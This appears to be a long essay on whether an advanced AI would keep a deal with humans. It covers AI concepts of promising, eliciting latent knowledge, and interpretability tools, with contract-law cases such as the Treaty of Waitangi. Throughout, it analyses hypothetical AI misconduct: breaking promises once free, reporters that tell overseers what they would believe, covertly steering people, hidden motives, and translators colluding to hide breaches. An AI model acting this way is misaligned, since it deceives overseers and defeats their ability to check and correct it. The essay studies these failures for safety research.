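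TsviBT, a commenter on *Honorable AI*, similarly suggested that being honest with everyone may be natural only for minds with very limited powers, and that a more capable mind would find it more advantageous to be honest only with those who can tell whether it is being honest. If an AI's concept of a promise had this boundary, it wouldn't think it had broken a promise to people by ignoring the deal, because in its view it had never made them one.

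People also limit when they treat a promise as binding. European powers broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist, though some rulers have rewarded foreign supporters generously even after they no longer needed them. The form of a promise can matter too. Another commenter on *Honorable AI* cites a 2010 experiment by Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg, in which people who wrote a promise in their own words were more likely to treat their partner well, but people who made a standard promise, much like ticking a box, were not. Signing the example deal might be closer to ticking a box.

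### Promises made when young

Even if the AI that signs the deal shares our concept of a promise, its successor may not consider itself bound by it. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests regarding the weaker and the smarter AI as different people. The weaker one may behave like an honourable human because people trained it to talk like one, and it may mean what it says. The smarter one, looking back with far more understanding, may feel no more obliged to keep the promise than most adults feel to keep promises they made at the age of four.

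The site warns against leaning too heavily on this comparison, which leaves out an important difference. We excuse adults from childhood promises largely because a four-year-old doesn't understand what a promise involves. Kaarel's AI would be about as capable as an able human adult, and it would know when it signed that its future self would have to do the work. A closer comparison might be someone who takes out a mortgage at 30 and still owes the money at 55, however much they have changed. But the AI might change far more than that, and while a lender can take the house if the borrower stops paying, people have no comparable remedy once the AI is free.

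TsviBT defends going back on some promises, using the example of a deal with the Baby-Eaters, aliens from a science-fiction story who eat their own children. TsviBT argues that someone who made such a deal and later became much wiser should reconsider it, and should probably break it if that meant fewer children died. TsviBT has gone back on one major set of commitments to people in the past decade, after thinking it over, and believes that anyone worth cooperating with would understand why.

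Most people think a promise stops being binding if keeping it would be terrible enough. An AI could have a concept of promising with the same exception and still abandon the deal because it had different views about what is terrible. If it came to see the ban on advanced AI as a ban on billions of minds that deserved to exist, it could sincerely decide that no decent agent would keep such a promise.

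### How common honour might be

*Honorable AI* argues for expecting some AIs to keep their word anyway. Kaarel imagines picking a random planet where evolution has produced creatures about as intelligent as people, then picking one of them. It almost certainly wouldn't share human values, which depend on the details of human history. Kaarel thinks it is much more likely to be honourable enough for the deal, because two fairly simple traits would be enough. The creature would have to never lie, and it would have to be able to commit itself, meaning that it can turn itself into someone who will do a thing and can tell whether that change has worked.

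1. People offer the deal and ask the creature whether it will do its part.
2. Since it never lies, it can only answer truthfully, whether the answer is yes or no.
3. It prefers the deal to no deal, so it would like to be able to say yes truthfully.
4. It makes itself into someone who will keep the deal, and then says yes.

The creature never has to like people for this argument to work. It also doesn't have to be honest with much weaker minds, because it makes the promise when the two sides are about equally capable.

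In the discussion below the note, Kaarel puts the chance that a random creature is honourable enough at about one in 10 billion, but claims that human values are far rarer and that people might find an honourable creature by searching. Another commenter estimates the chance at between one in 10 million and one in a thousand, arguing that many intelligent species would be better than people at reading one another. That reason may count against the deal, because creatures whose honour depends on reading each other might not extend it to people, who can't read them.

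Kaarel guesses that fewer than 100,000 people now alive, and perhaps fewer than 100, would keep such a promise to aliens, and doubts being one of them without years of practice. Most honourable people's integrity may fail in such a strange situation, where they would face little outside punishment for breaking the promise and have perhaps a million years to reconsider. Kaarel thinks the chance could be far lower for an AI, which did not evolve as humans did, if it learned mainly by working on mathematics and technology. Kaarel also expects that an AI trained on tests of integrity would only look honourable.

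The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Both imply that a randomly chosen advanced AI would probably not keep its word to people, but they differ on how closely an AI's honour has to match ours. A small error in a superintelligence's values could ruin everything it built. An odd concept of promising would matter less, provided that none of its exceptions covered its deal with people. But the exceptions most likely to cover that deal are for weak parties, parties who can't read minds, and promises made by an earlier self, and all three would apply.

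Honour is also simpler than human values partly because the complexity is in the wording of the promise, which even a perfectly honourable AI has to interpret.

### A promise to do what was meant

One solution would be for the AI to promise to apply each term as the signatories meant it. It would then compare its plans using its model of what they meant by "disturbance", even if its own concept was very different. The AI's model of people should improve as it becomes more capable, so it might also get better at keeping this promise. A change of ontology would do less damage, because the AI would still be trying to describe the same signatories, but in better terms. People also wouldn't have to choose between wording that is too vague and wording that is precise but wrong.

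*Honorable AI* lists a bolder version, in which the AI works out and keeps the promise people might have asked for if they had had more time to think. A commenter applies a similar idea to dividing the universe. The AI would promise to compensate people fairly, and decide what is fair once it understands how much danger they had been in. It might leave them 1% of the universe if there was a 99% chance that other AI would have destroyed them, and 99% if the chance was only 1%. This could be fairer than an arbitrary half, but a promise of half limits what the AI can take however its thinking develops, while a promise of a fair share doesn't.

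Any promise of this kind requires a decision about whose meaning counts. The signatories may have disagreed about uploads, or never thought about them. The AI might consult the people alive when the question comes up, but for the word "human" this can be circular, because whether uploads get a vote depends on whether they are human, and either answer can produce a vote that confirms it. Suppose there are 10 million born humans, of whom 6 million think uploads are not human, and 5 million uploads, who all think they are. Uploads lose by 6 million to 4 million if only born humans vote, but win by 9 million to 6 million if uploads vote too.

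Living people's views also depend on what the AI has done. In an old LessWrong discussion about how to make a safe wish, one participant noted that a genie could meet the wisher's standards by changing them to match its own behaviour. An AI that consults people in year 300 has had three centuries to influence them. Kaarel worries that an AI could reshape people almost completely just by choosing which options to offer them, even if they picked freely every time. Kaarel would have the AI promise not to steer or manipulate people, but "manipulate" would then also need to be interpreted.

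Relying on what the signatories meant when they signed avoids this, but they can answer new questions only while they are alive. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* points out that an AI with a limited task can ask its user before and during the work, provided it recognises that a case is ambiguous. After the signatories die, the AI has to predict their answers. Someone suggested to Yudkowsky (2015) that an AI acting on predicted answers would fail catastrophically only if its predictions were wrong or if asking people directly would have failed too. He agreed only on the condition that people would give the same answers without having lived through the earlier questions. A signatory who had spent years ruling on uploads might answer a question about linked minds differently from one without that experience.

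The AI also has to decide how much reflection to assume when it predicts what the signatories would have said. Their answer on the day of signing would be limited by what they knew then. After a century of study, their answer may have little to do with the text they signed. They might have concluded that the ban should last ten years, or that the AI should get nothing. Kaarel expects both sides to notice later how the agreement could have been better, and doesn't settle whether they should be free to switch. The more reflection the promise allows, the less the written deal limits the AI, and the more its obligations depend on predictions that people would struggle to check.

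The promise is circular because the AI has to interpret the word "meant". Suppose it takes what people meant to be whatever they would accept without objecting. The signatories could add a clause saying that it must interpret "meant" as they meant it, but the AI would then look for a reading of "meant" that they would accept without objecting. If they can't notice what is wrong with its present reading, that reading meets the test, and the clause changes nothing.

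Some circles of this kind can be escaped. Somebody who knows 500 words of English can use them to ask what another word means, and may discover along the way that they had misunderstood one of the 500, but somebody who knows no English can't begin. Bensinger's seed was like the person who knows no English, since an order to start understanding our sentences only works on a system that already understands that order. A present-day language model is much closer to the person who knows 500 words. It was trained on countless conversations in which one person says "that's not what I meant" and explains, so its concept of meaning may be good enough to improve with use. If so, the promise would reduce the problem from five terms to one, for which people have unusually good examples.

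The AI still needs a reason to keep this promise. It can borrow the human meaning of "disturb" from its model of people, but knowing what people count as a promise doesn't make it feel bound by one. At least one concept has to be the AI's own, namely its sense of what it must do once it has given its word. That concept has to cover a promise that an earlier, weaker version of the AI made to people. Otherwise, the AI could know exactly what the signatories meant by every clause, including the word "promise", and still take the whole universe.

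## How people could tell a faithful translation from a convincing one

Suppose the AI in the example deal does feel bound by its promise, and in year 200 it reports that "human life was not disturbed". The people alive then could not have written this report themselves, because they don't know everything the AI has done and might not understand it if they did. The report may accurately describe what happened in human terms. But an AI that had disturbed people only in ways they never noticed could send the same report, and it would match everything they had seen.

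### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this problem through an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. The system's predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate predicted videos, and the system carries out actions whose predicted video they would rate highly. Anyone can understand a simple plan, such as locking the door when a robber approaches. But a search through many plans may find a long, incomprehensible one in which the video shows the diamond on its pedestal only because a picture of it covers the camera.

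The predictor must represent that picture somehow, or it could not have predicted the video. This is latent knowledge, which shapes the predictions without being visible in them. Extra cameras would help only until the system found plans that produced misleading footage on all of them.

Christiano and colleagues prefer to question the predictor through a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on scenes where they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully about scenes where they are not. Training could produce either of two kinds of reporter.

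- A direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether that point is in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad.
- A human simulator takes the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
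|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a fake picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

Only the last scene separates the two reporters, and people can't train on it because they would wrongly label it "yes". If such a scene got into the training set by mistake, it would favour the human simulator. As long as people train only on cases they judge correctly, the true answer and the answer people would believe are always the same.

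People could widen the set of cases they can judge. For example, an operator could tamper with the camera herself, fool an observer, and then label the scene truthfully. That label would penalise a reporter that simulates the observer. But a reporter could simulate a more thorough observer, who checks for every software fault that a human operator might have exploited. That reporter would pass the new tests and still fail if the AI exploited some effect in transistors that nobody knew about. AI assistants could teach people more about transistors, but a reporter could then simulate the better-informed people.

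### Why a larger mismatch favours the simulator

If both reporters do equally well in training, the outcome depends on what else the training method favours, and many methods favour simplicity. This seems to help the direct translator, because it only has to specify which parts of the predictor correspond to each human concept. A human simulator has to contain a whole working model of human beliefs, even to answer one question about a diamond.

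However, the simulator's size depends only on how complicated people's model of the world is, while the translator grows as the AI's ontology gets further from theirs. Christiano and colleagues consider a reporter that has to count the people in a room. If the predictor represents the room as solid objects, the translation is short. It gets longer as the representation moves to molecules, then atoms, then fields.

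Suppose the simulator takes a million bits to describe and each level between the two ontologies adds 300,000 bits to the translator. With three levels, the translator is slightly simpler, at 900,000 bits. With four, it takes 1.2 million bits, and a training method biased toward simpler reporters would produce the simulator. A faithful translation exists in both cases, and the training examples could be the same.

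Christiano and colleagues use physics mainly for illustration and don't think that kind of mismatch is very likely. An AI might instead predict society from large-scale laws about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. It could then decide which books a million teenagers should come across. A translator would need a long chain of steps to get from the spread of ideas to the life of one teenager. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messier mismatch, in which much of the AI's thinking isn't made of anything people would recognise as concepts.

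Learning the AI's model would not necessarily help people either. Christiano and colleagues discuss a method that searches for the change to people's own model that would most improve their predictions. In the worst case, the most predictive model has no concept of a "diamond". People who adopted it could forecast the video perfectly but would have lost the concept they wanted to ask about, much as Bob's tally forecasts the coin flips without representing the coin's bias.

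### Two remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test training methods with a game. A builder proposes a method, and a breaker tries to describe a possible world in which it produces a reporter that withholds what the AI knows. That world doesn't have to be likely, so a method that loses the game may still work in practice.

One of the more promising ideas is to reward reporters that need little computation. A human simulator has to run through the human model's reasoning, while a direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. A refined version also counts the computation the predictor needed to produce each result the reporter uses. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen tears an hour later. A direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. A human simulator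 has to wait until the predictor has worked out the rest of the video, because what people will believe depends on the tear.

The breaker replies with a more careful robber, who first makes sure that the camera will always show the diamond and that nobody will ever find out. At this point, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may or may not take it. The quickest reporter therefore answers "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. The same could happen with the teenagers' books, because the AI might work out that nobody will ever notice long before it works out how many careers will change.

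Another idea is to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world has hardly changed. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's report on a contest for solutions to this problem, describes a robber who puts up a screen in one second, then tries again in half a second, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames of the video. The last two attempts are almost identical, so a direct translator gives the same answer to both. A human simulator reports the theft on the first nine attempts and reports that the diamond is safe on the tenth.

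Applying this penalty requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious one is how much the predictor's internal state has changed. But a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence is a tiny change that reverses its meaning, so a truthful reporter's answers would change sharply too. Broader consistency checks could also fail, because training might produce a reporter that gives whichever set of answers looks consistent to people.

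The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. It gave its main prizes to ideas that survived every counterexample it had published, then described new counterexamples to them. According to the Longterm Wiki, no proposal has yet survived this cycle of proposals and counterexamples. The counterexamples don't show how often ordinary training would produce a direct translator, which researchers can learn only from real models.

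### Putting internal activity into words

Mallen and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. They trained language models to give systematically false answers and looked for the true ones in the models' internal activity. But the researchers already knew the true answers, and nothing suggests that the models' concepts differed from theirs.

Newer tools give their answers in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to take a model's internal activity as input and answer English questions about it. The training set of about a million examples consisted of questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks in which the oracle had to guess nearby words. The researchers then tested the oracles on models with secrets, a kind of model not used in the training.

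One group of models gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internal activity. When a model was following a hidden instruction, the oracle identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Other models had learned facts about a hundred invented people, such as their favourite food and sport. The oracle was given only the activity produced by a sentence containing a person's name, and it gave the right fact about 14% of the time for the openly available models and 35% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

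The answers appeared nowhere in the text, so the oracles were getting real information from the activity. But Karvonen and colleagues found that the oracles often guessed wrong and tended to answer even when they had little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) covers blind spots, where a concept can be present in the activity without the oracle putting it into words. If an oracle never mentioned a disturbance, people could not conclude that the AI hadn't represented one.

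*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method whose main training needs no correct answers from people. One language model, the verbaliser, describes a piece of an LLM's internal activity in English, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards a close match between the original and rebuilt activity. Anthropic reports that the descriptions also become more informative as the match improves.

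*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether such descriptions reveal what a model doesn't report when asked. One test used English essays by people with nine native languages. A model answered questions about hidden facts, such as the writer's native language, using either the text or descriptions of its own activity while reading the text. The model answered more accurately with the descriptions for nearly every wording of the question. In a harder test, according to Noqta, AI agents using the method found a model's hidden motives 12 to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for other methods.

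*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives good evidence against sceptics' suspicion that verbalisers merely recover the text a model has been reading. When three versions of a model, each with a different secret word, read the same message, the verbaliser produced three different answers.

A more serious objection is that a description can identify activity without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early system whose descriptions picked out the right activity from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple classifiers were better at determining what kind of activity it was. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both halves of a natural language autoencoder first learn from Claude's summaries of text that a model has just read. This keeps the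 descriptions readable, but it may also steer the verbaliser towards describing the text.

### What a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did without a second model. Working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured how a small change in its internal activity would affect its chance of producing each word in its vocabulary, at once or later in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts to find what the activity generally disposes the model to say. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is:

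word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the activity at one layer of the network, J is the average effect of a change in h on the final layer, and W is the table the model uses to turn its final layer into a score for each word. The highest-scoring words serve as a description of h.

In one experiment, researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared among the top words. In another, they had it think of a sport, and the top word was "soccer". When they replaced the internal activity for "soccer" with that for "rugby", the model reported that it had thought of rugby. The words therefore correspond to something that affects what the model reports.

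The researchers also split each concept's representation into a part that a few such words could capture and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation in the activity, but replacing it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder did so in 5%. Most of the representation therefore has very little influence on what the model can report about itself.

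This matters less if the unreportable part handles only routine work. According to Anthropic, models that couldn't use the reportable part still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost their more advanced abilities. A plan to deceive people would probably need those abilities. In a model trained to write malicious code, the top words included "secretly" and "trick".

In another experiment, however, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the same passage with different tasks. "Past" appeared among the top words when the model had to say when the events took place, but never when it had to continue the passage, even though it used the past tense correctly. A model can therefore use a property without being ready to name it, and an AI's plans could depend on how much they disturb people without "disturb" ever appearing among the top words.

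### Concepts that have no word

All of these tools describe internal activity in human language, which limits them when an AI's concept has no human equivalent. This is most obvious in the method that scores words. Its basic version covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so an unfamiliar concept might appear as several loosely related words or not at all. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the method to phrases, but its candidate phrases also come from text.

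Oracles have a related problem, because researchers can check an oracle's answers only if they already know the right ones. For example, they know that a model's secret word is "gold" because somebody trained the model to keep that word secret. For a concept that people don't have, researchers would have no known answer to compare with the oracle's.

Autoencoders look more promising, since their training rewards a match between the original and reconstructed activity, and people needn't know what either means. A long description might convey an unfamiliar concept by combining familiar ones. But the verbaliser and the reconstructor might also come to use ordinary words with meanings people don't know, like the machine-only synonyms found in earlier experiments. People might then read a clear sentence about "calm neighbourhoods" and understand something quite different from what the reconstructor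 recovered, even though the reconstructed activity matched the original very closely.

To find out whether a tool can convey such a concept, researchers would need an independent way to tell when the concept applies. The AlphaZero study could use the quality of the grandmasters' moves, but "disturb" has no comparable score. The experiments so far have mostly recovered human concepts that a model was using or hiding, which is easier than translating a native concept that people lack.

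### "Human life was not disturbed"

The AI's report in year 200 combines facts about what it did with a judgement about what counts as a disturbance. Christiano and colleagues mostly want answers to what they call narrow questions, which already make sense to people and have a clear answer for anyone who understands what happened. If the AI has been choosing teenagers' books, "Did you choose which books they came across?" is a narrow question, but "Was human life disturbed?" isn't, because people who know what happened could still disagree about the answer. People would do better to ask for the facts and decide for themselves whether they amount to a disturbance.

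People would still have to think of the right questions. Christiano and colleagues suggest asking whether the ordinary explanation for what people see is the true one. If people look healthy and content on camera, the ordinary explanation is that they are. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, the people might be actors, or tiny computers might be controlling some of their neurons. The reporter doesn't have to explain how the computers work, as long as it doesn't claim that the ordinary explanation is true.

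This works only where people have an explanation in mind. If Bob answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, people assume that he remembers it. The reporter would be wrong to confirm this if a machine in his head had supplied the answer. But if Bob picks 7 as a random number, nobody expects an explanation beyond chance. Christiano and colleagues accept that a reporter might then fail to mention a machine that had nudged him in some way people couldn't understand.

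A teenager's discovery of a book in a library also looks like chance. But people understand what it means to arrange books, so a direct translator would admit to doing so if they asked. They could also ask whether as many teenagers would have entered the field if the AI had done nothing. The AI must have some estimate of the answer, because it chose the books to reduce that number. A human simulator would deny any interference, because people have no reason to suspect the books. Existing tools would not reliably expose the deception, because they often miss even a single secret word.

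Christiano and colleagues hope that narrow questions will be enough. They argue that if things are going well, it should be obvious whether people are alive, healthy and happy, and that any doubt about this is itself a warning. That is reasonable for the first few decades of the deal, but centuries of careful self-improvement could make unclear cases normal even if nothing has gone wrong.

The reporter would also have to remain truthful as the AI is upgraded. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's contest was to start with a simple predictor, for which direct translation is easy, and adjust the reporter slightly with each upgrade. This could fail if an upgrade adds a second, quite different way of predicting the world. The AI may hardly use it at first, but a direct translator would need a new component for it, and a human simulator might be simpler to add. The reporter could then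 be truthful about drones, which the AI still represents in the old way, and look more trustworthy each time people checked those answers. But it could tell people whatever they would believe about anything the AI represents in the new way.

### Comparing several translators

People could train many reporters and compare their answers instead of relying on one. Suppose ten reporters each have a 20% chance of missing a disturbance. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million.

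But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the training method produces human simulators. All ten translators would then miss any disturbance that people can't see, so the chance of a joint failure is at least 10%, and adding a thousand more from the same method would not bring it below 10%. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* describes how to get fewer made-up answers from an oracle by questioning it several times and keeping only the answers that mostly agree. This removes mistakes that vary between attempts but not those common to every attempt.

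The Alignment Research Center considered training different reporters and requiring them to agree. This can help only if some of them are already direct translators. If training favours one kind of human simulator, many reporters will be of that kind and will agree with one another, so selecting for agreement will favour them even more.

People could instead investigate whenever any translator reports a disturbance, so one direct translator might be enough. But if 100 translators each independently raise a false alarm about 1% of harmless reports, 63% of harmless reports will draw at least one objection. People would then have to work out which objections were right, and they may have no way to do that for the teenagers' books. Rewarding translators for objecting would produce more objections, including false ones.

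AI translators with goals of their own may also all prefer the same answer. Each might want people to believe that the deal is working, perhaps because it expects people to shut down every AI if they find a breach. Even honest translators may make the same error if they all learned from human writing, which seldom mentions disturbances that nobody noticed. An activation oracle is usually a modified copy of the model it reads, so it may miss some of the same things.

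Translators are therefore more useful if they differ in how they work as well as in the data they learned from. An oracle, a method that scores words and an investigator with records of people's careers would be less likely to make the same mistake than three translators of the same kind. If they disagreed, people would at least know that something needed explaining.

The example deal makes such comparisons harder over time. Following the AI of year 700 would probably take a translator that is itself an advanced AI, and the AI has promised to prevent anyone from creating one. People could keep the translators they had when they signed the deal, but they built those to read a much simpler mind.

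## How terms could be written so that a difference in concepts does less harm

People who can't be sure what an AI means by "disturb" can still decide how much of their agreement with it depends on that word. Lawyers have long experience with this, because the two sides of an agreement often understand it differently and find out only when something goes wrong.

### Two ships, a shipment of chicken and a treaty

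A merchant agreed in Liverpool to sell 125 bales of Indian cotton that would arrive from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name left Bombay, one in October and the other in December. The buyers said they had meant the October ship and refused cotton from the December one, so the seller sued in the Court of Exchequer. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), his lawyer argued that the contract was for cotton, and that the ship's name mattered only if the ship sank on the way. One judge compared the case to selling wine from a particular estate when two estates share a name. The buyers' lawyer argued that the two sides had never agreed on the same thing, so nothing bound them. The court stopped him at that point and ruled for the buyers without giving reasons.

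This contract was easy to undo because the seller still had the cotton and the buyers still had their money. Nobody could undo the example deal in this way once the AI was free.

A court can also enforce a contract that the parties understood differently. In 1957 a Swiss company bought frozen chicken from a New York exporter. It wanted young birds for broiling and frying, but the larger birds it received were older ones suitable for stewing. In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp*, Friendly (1960) had to decide whether "chicken" covered the older birds. The buyer said it had used the English word "chicken" in its mostly German cables because the German "Huhn" includes stewing birds. But when the seller asked the buyer's go-between what kind he wanted, he answered "any kind of chickens". The contract also called for government inspection, and the government's regulations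 listed stewing chicken as one of six classes of chicken. The buyer had also offered 33 cents a pound for the larger birds, when young birds of that size cost 35 to 37.

Witnesses from the poultry trade disagreed about what the word meant. Friendly never decided which meaning was right, or whether the buyer had sincerely meant young birds. The buyer relied on the narrower meaning, so it had to prove that the contract used the word that way, and it failed. The contract provided for arbitration by the New York Produce Exchange, but neither side used it.

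The Treaty of Waitangi is closer to the example deal, because one side had no equivalent for the other's central concept. A representative of the British Crown and more than 40 Māori chiefs, or rangatira, signed the treaty in New Zealand on 6 February 1840. In the English text, the chiefs gave up "sovereignty", which had no direct equivalent in Māori society, according to the Waitangi Tribunal's *Signing of te Tiriti*. The Māori text used "kawanatanga", a word the translators had adapted from English. Māori knew it from the New Testament, where it was used in connection with figures such as Pontius Pilate, and from the Governor of New South Wales. The Māori text also promised that tribes would keep their "rangatiratanga", or chiefly authority, while the English text promised them their lands, forests and fisheries. More than 500 Māori signed the treaty during 1840, but only 39 of them signed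 a sheet with the English text.

The British also explained the treaty aloud. NZHistory, a New Zealand government website, suggests that these explanations may have mattered more at the time than the differences between the texts.

In 1975, 135 years after the signing, an Act of Parliament gave the Waitangi Tribunal the task of deciding the issues that those differences raise. The Tribunal's *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) reports that the chiefs agreed to let the Governor control British settlers but kept authority over their own people and land. Where the two populations mixed, the chiefs would have expected to negotiate case by case. The Tribunal held that Britain was responsible for making its intentions clear because it had drafted and explained the treaty. The Tribunal's *Relevant findings from Wai 1040 Te Paparahi o Te Raki* adds that the Māori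 text deserves special weight because the chiefs signed and understood it.

The Tribunal can interpret the treaty, but its recommendations are not legally binding (Te Ao Māori News, 2025). In 2026 it found that ministers had breached the treaty's principles by deciding, without consulting Māori, to standardise, weaken or repeal treaty clauses across many laws. It asked them to pause. *Government rejects Tribunal call to halt Treaty Clause Review* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) reports that the government intended to continue, and that the prime minister defended the review as a way to make the clauses clear and consistent.

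The Tribunal's rule about drafting would count against the people in the example deal, since they write the deal. They could reduce this risk by having the AI restate every term in its own words, with examples, before anyone signs.

### What custom and courts add

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what each party must do in every situation that might arise. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because the parties can't foresee everything and they save time by leaving out unlikely cases. Some promises are also pointless to write down because no court could check whether anyone had kept them.

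Incomplete contracts still work, because custom and courts supply much of what they leave out. In 2019, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, compared the goal that designers give an AI to an incomplete contract. If you hire somebody to carry boxes across a room, they will walk around a vase in the way, even though you never mentioned vases. They know that the job includes not breaking things, and a court would agree. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes lacks this understanding, so it may knock the vase over.

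The chicken case shows how a court decides whether a custom applies to a newcomer. The seller had only just entered the poultry trade, so the buyer had to prove either that the seller knew of the supposed custom of using "chicken" to mean young birds, or that the custom was so well known that he must have known of it. A present-day language model would often meet the first test, actual knowledge, because it has read what people in thousands of trades write about their work.

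In the example deal, the AI would have to know human customs and also treat them as part of what it had promised. A human seller who ignores the customs of the trade can lose in court, but the AI would face no such penalty once it was free. Custom also can't settle questions about linked minds or dividing up the universe, because no customs for them exist yet.

### Measures and lists of cases

The simplest way to avoid a disputed concept is to replace it with a quantity that both sides can measure, such as money, energy or time. Two minds with very different ontologies can probably agree on when a year has passed. They can also agree on whether $4,000 has reached a bank account, if both understand what an account is.

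Measurement works well when people want the thing being measured, but badly when that thing is only a sign of what they want. The Swiss buyer specified the birds' weight and grade and had no complaint about either. It wanted tender meat, which the contract didn't mention. Transformer describes a similar danger in offers to AI systems. A company might promise a model $5,000 for each piece of evidence that the model has schemed against it. The company wants to learn about past scheming, but the model could take the offer as a reason to scheme more and keep the evidence.

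A measure can also stop working as the world changes. The deal could define an "advanced AI attempt" as any program that uses more than a fixed amount of computing. But if better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, after 20 years an ability that once required the full limit would require about a millionth of it. Lowering the limit to compensate might eventually ban other programs that use a lot of computing, such as weather forecasting.

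Setting a ceiling on the measure helps. An AI that has to minimise noise complaints has a reason to keep looking for stranger ways to prevent them, while one that has to keep bedroom noise below 30 decibels can stop looking once it has done that. It is then less likely to settle on a plan that exploits a difference between the measure and what people meant. But the ceiling doesn't protect against disturbances that make no noise.

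When no single quantity captures a concept, people can list cases and decide them in advance. For example, the government's list of six classes of chicken was useful in court partly because officials had written it before the dispute and for another purpose, so neither side could have shaped it to win. The signatories could attach rulings to their agreement on uploads, linked minds, nightly drones and the secret selection of teenagers' books.

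Each ruling removes some possible misunderstandings. If ten kinds of case are undecided, rulings on six of them reduce the possible extensions of the term from 1,024 to 16. Well-chosen pairs of cases can also reveal the reason behind the rulings. If an upload counts as human when the original person has died, but not when the original is still alive, the AI learns that people are concerned about duplicates. It could then better guess how people would rule on two uploads of the same person, a case the list might not mention.

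A list is weakest on cases the signatories couldn't anticipate, and after several centuries most of the hard cases may be like that. It therefore needs a default, much as the chicken case needed a rule about which side had to prove its meaning. The deal could require the AI to treat any new kind of being as human until somebody rules otherwise. That would protect people's strange descendants, but someone could evade the ban by building an advanced AI that looked like a new kind of person. A safer rule, both for those descendants and for the ban, would let the AI pause the being until it got a ruling but never destroy it.

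### Questions and interpreters

The New York exporter did well to ask what kind of chickens the buyer wanted. The deal could likewise require the AI to ask whenever a term is unclear. The deal should also name who can answer, because the Swiss buyer later claimed that its go-between had no authority to interpret the order.

The way an AI asks what a term means also matters, because it is quicker to compare interpretations than results. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) discusses a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The designer might think of bright colours, rounded letters and cartoons, when the client wanted less text and bold shapes that a child could understand from across the room. If the client replies that the result is too childish, the designer may change the colours but not the text. If the designer first said that "appealing"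 seems to be about colour, lettering and pictures, the client would notice at once that the amount of text was missing.

Subramonyam and colleagues break an interpretation down into the features somebody considers relevant, the values those features should have, the limits on combining them and their relative importance. People and an AI can differ on any of these. Both might consider sleep, careers and friendships relevant to "disturb", for example, but the AI might still give careers far too little weight. Showing people two plans, one that disrupts sleep and one that harms careers, would reveal this difference faster than asking them to define the word.

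An AI asks only if it notices that a case is unclear. If it takes "disturb" to mean "cause complaints", it won't doubt that the teenagers' books are harmless, so it won't ask about them. The duty to ask should not depend only on the AI's doubts. People could also require it to describe any plan that affects more than 1,000 people, however sure it is that the plan is allowed. They would also have to limit the number of questions. If the AI inspects 10 million computers a day and one in 10,000 is unclear, people would have to answer 1,000 questions a day for 1,000 years.

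The AI could put its questions to a neutral interpreter instead of the other party. The judge in the chicken case could understand the evidence, had no stake in the result and could enforce his decision. The Waitangi Tribunal has the knowledge but cannot enforce its decisions. An interpreter of the example deal would have even less power, since nobody could overrule the AI, and the interpreter's rulings would count only if the AI had promised to obey them. That promise would at least be easier to interpret than one about disturbance, because a ruling such as "Do not place these books" leaves much less room for misunderstanding than "disturb human life as little as possible". An interpreter with the authority to choose can also decide cases where the human concept has no settled answer.

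Over 1,000 years, though, more than 30 generations of people would serve as interpreters, and the AI could influence whom they admired and what they read. An AI interpreter might last longer and understand more, but the deal would have to exempt it from the ban on other advanced AI, and people would have to build it before they released the first AI. They would then have to trust two AI systems, which might have the same blind spots.

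### Deals with present-day systems

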